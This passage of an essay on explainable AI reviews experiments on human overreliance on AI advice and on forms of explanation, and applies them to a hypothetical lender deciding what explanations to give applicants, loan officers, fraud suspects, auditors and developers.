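*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the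 AI's advice. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

| Design | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing prevented many of the errors that the AI caused, but on the questions the AI got wrong, participants were still much less accurate than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. A lender would therefore benefit from forcing if wrong advice is especially expensive, for example because it leads to large bad loans.

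The three designs did not differ significantly from each other. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more than others on the full task, which also included choosing the best replacement. Participants tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a lender that asks its officers which design they prefer may well choose the wrong one.

Long experiments may exaggerate overreliance, the problem that forcing is meant to solve. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, had 47 people judge 50 biographies each, and overreliance generally rose as they went on. Splitting the work into short sessions did not settle whether fatigue was the cause. These conditions are much like those of an officer with 40 files a day, but unlike those of a patient who asks about one diagnosis.

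### Making the explanation cheap to check

People may accept wrong outputs because checking them is too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the studies, a simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

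1. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes, with 50 × 50 squares, it reduced overreliance.
2. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, although they described the same path. They were harder to check against the maze.
3. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version.
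4. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.
5. People placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations of harder mazes.

These results support the conjecture that the effort of checking matters. They seem to contradict the biography experiment, where explanations helped only on easy cases, but the two tasks are hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone who sees a path go through a wall knows that it is wrong, whereas a hard biography has several plausible answers that no amount of checking can decide between. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction.

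Only some parts of a loan assessment are easy to check. The software can show each figure next to the document it came from and mark any mismatch in colour, such as debts of €900 in the application and €1,200 on the bank statement. The lender can then see the mismatch at a glance, but no display can make the weight that the network gave a figure as easy to check.

Access to source documents can also help when explanations are written. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants judged claims using an AI's prediction and could open the underlying evidence alongside it. They judged the claims successfully whichever explanation they saw. About two-thirds opened every document, and almost everyone opened at least one for each claim. People relied less on the AI when they used the evidence, but they chose whether to open it, so more careful participants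 may have opened it more often.

### Explanations on request

The button in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment revealed both the AI's suggestion and its explanation, so the result does not show what happens when a lender displays the score and hides only the explanation behind a button. An officer who has already seen the score may leave the explanation unread because she prefers not to know how the score came about.

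Loan applicants are better served by explanations on request. Approved applicants rarely need a page of reasons, and refused applicants can get a short letter first and more detail if they ask. They should not have to know technical terms or pay a fee to get it. A lender that offers explanations on request should also record how many people ask and whether they succeed on appeal more often than those who don't. If they do, the short letter is leaving out something useful.

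### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that AI systems stop recommending an answer and justifying it, and instead give people evidence for and against each option they are considering. He calls this evaluative AI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) illustrates it with a skin lesion. The system rules out unlikely conditions and lists several plausible ones, including melanoma, with the evidence for and against each, and the doctor makes the diagnosis.

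Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system around the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a feature x, this is

weight = log [ P(x given h) / P(x given not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In an invented loan example, the hypothesis is that the applicant will default. Among borrowers who default, 60% have high debts, compared with 30% of those who repay, so high debts have a weight of log 2 ≈ +0.69. Ten years in the same job has a weight of log 0.25 ≈ −1.39, because it is true of 10% of those who default and 40% of those who repay. For an applicant with both features, the weights add up to about −0.69 if the features are independent within each group, which halves the odds of default. An officer who sees both weights knows that the evidence is mixed, which a recommendation to approve would hide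 if given alone.

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong on half of the 12 houses.

| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, with the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
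| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Showing evidence for every option also led to slightly better judgements overall and took no more time. But the gain depends on how often the model is wrong. With this evidence, participants followed 20.6 points fewer wrong answers than with a recommendation, but missed 6.6 points more right ones. Even if everyone who stopped following a wrong answer had found the right one, the two effects would cancel out at a model accuracy of 20.6 / (20.6 + 6.6) ≈ 76%. Above that accuracy, a recommendation would produce more correct answers if the effects stayed the same. The evidence can also mislead people. Le and colleagues report that when it pointed to the wrong price for one house, all participants followed it.

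Newer tests are less favourable. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme connected some of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than the others, and took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. But recommendations, with or without an explanation, made people say "yes" on weaker evidence, and knowing more about the task did not prevent this. People who saw only evidence needed about as much of it to say "yes" as people without AI.

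This matters when one kind of error does more harm than the other. A fraud team that accepts weaker evidence will accuse more honest applicants, even if its overall accuracy stays the same. Since the experiment used word puzzles, a lender should measure the effect on its own fraud team.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested other ways of making advice less directive. It gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians chose a treatment that experts had rated optimal in 47.1% of cases without AI, 56.3% when the AI recommended one treatment, 47.9% when it listed several to consider, and 42.9% when it listed several to avoid.

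The only statistically significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid, and no format differed significantly from working without AI. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time, but physicians often changed a poor recommendation to a similar, better treatment. These results show that experts can do well with a single recommendation and that less directive advice is not always better, although the study did not directly test Miller's proposal.

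*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing evaluative AI on computational argumentation, a formal way of representing claims and the arguments for and against them. Miller concedes that recommendations may be best for decisions at scale. A lender with thousands of small applications could therefore keep recommendations for most of them and give the evidence for and against instead where a mistake would be serious.

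### What can replace an explanation

If no form of explanation works, the recipient still needs something. The best replacement depends on what he wanted the explanation for.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know how often it has been wrong for people like her. For a tested group of n people with error rate e, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √( e(1 − e) / n )

With an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for a group of 100 people and 1.2 points for 2,500. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but usually contains fewer people, so a hospital should publish the group's size along with the rate. A lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused, so it could approve a small random sample of those just below its threshold and accept the losses.

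A system can also state its uncertainty about the individual case. An estimated 71% chance of repayment is useful only if about 71 of every 100 applicants with that score repay, which the lender can check for the loans it has made. Even accurate probabilities may not change what people do. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. They did not do significantly better than those who saw only the suggestion and explanation.

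A loan applicant may care less about his score than about what he could do to get the loan. The lender can tell him with a counterfactual, which describes changes that would lead to approval. This is also an explanation, but it can replace an account of how the network weighed 21 features. The lender should rerun the network with those changes before promising anything, and guarantee the result for a fixed period. For example, it could promise to approve him if he documents debt payments of €600 within six months and nothing else has changed. The guarantee protects him if the lender replaces its model in the meantime.

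Human review can replace an explanation when the recipient wants somebody to correct a mistake or make an exception. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and enough time to read the file. She should form her own view before she sees the network's score, because otherwise she may only repeat it, and the appeal would do little for the applicant.

### Conditions for withholding

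The grounds and costs together suggest six conditions. A provider is justified in withholding an explanation from someone with a claim to it only if all of them hold:

1. It has measured the harm for this group and this form of explanation, or can show exactly how the harm would arise. A general worry about gaming is not enough.
2. It has tried other forms, and the harm remains.
3. It withholds only the harmful part, and only while the harm lasts.
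4. It keeps a record from which an auditor can obtain the full explanation. This removes most of the cover that secrecy gives a dishonest provider.
5. It tells the recipient that it is withholding something and gives the general reason.
6. The recipient can appeal to someone who is able to see what he cannot and can change the decision.

If a person freely declines an explanation, most of these conditions are unnecessary, but the provider should still keep the record and the route of appeal. A law that requires an explanation overrides all of the conditions. Sometimes the law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it suspects him of money laundering. The bank then cannot meet the fifth condition, and independent supervision matters more because the customer doesn't know he has anything to contest.

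Providers can easily claim to meet the sixth condition, so somebody should test it. An auditor could submit 50 test files with known mistakes to the appeals process and count how many the reviewers correct. The process is not a safeguard if they correct only five of the 50.

### One lender, five recipients

Suppose the lender that refuses applicants below 75% also uses its network to flag applications that look fraudulent.

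An applicant who is refused a loan should receive the data the lender used, the threshold, at least one counterfactual, and a way to appeal. None of the five grounds for withholding justifies leaving these out of an ordinary refusal. The lender can omit the attributions, which the applicant cannot check and a competitor might exploit. It should never send him other borrowers' records. If the lender fears that he will hide his debts, it can ask for proof that he has repaid them.

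Whether to show the loan officer attributions depends on the lender's own trial. Suppose officers who see attributions approve more bad loans than officers who see only the score, and a clearer layout does not help. The lender can then remove the attributions from the decision screen. The screen should still show her where each figure came from and how accurate the network has been for similar applicants. If the score is between 70% and 80%, the system hides it until she has recorded her own judgement. It does the same for a random sample of other applications, since the network can also be wrong when its confidence is high. She can see the attributions after she has decided. If they show that the applicant's address lowered the score, she has to refer the case to an auditor.

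Withholding an explanation is easiest to justify when the user is suspected of fraud, but many suspects are innocent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and the network flags 90 of them along with 2% of the 9,900 honest ones (198). Then 69% of the 288 people it flags are honest.

The lender should not reveal which signals raised suspicion, because a criminal would avoid them next time. Unless the law forbids it, the lender can tell the applicant that it needs to check his identity and is withholding the details to prevent fraud. It can then ask for something that an honest person can easily provide and an impostor cannot, such as a visit to a branch with a passport. A trained investigator who can see the signals should decide any appeal. If the applicant turns out to be honest, the lender should remove the flag and assess his application normally. If it then refuses him, it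 should give him the same explanation as anyone else.

The auditor should have access to everything, including the fraud signals and the results of the trial with loan officers. A duty of confidentiality and a secure computer deal with the risks of copying and leaked data. The lender doesn't have to calculate attributions for every application in advance. If it stores the input, the version of the network, the baseline and the random seed, the auditor can calculate them later. But if a language model wrote any of the reasons that an officer or applicant saw, the lender must keep the original text, because a new run may produce different reasons.

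The developer needs the most detailed explanations, from several methods and for many applications at once. She does not need borrowers' names or addresses, so the lender can replace them with codes. She should also examine explanations of approvals, because a refused applicant may complain about an error, but someone who gets a loan he cannot afford has little reason to complain until he misses a payment.
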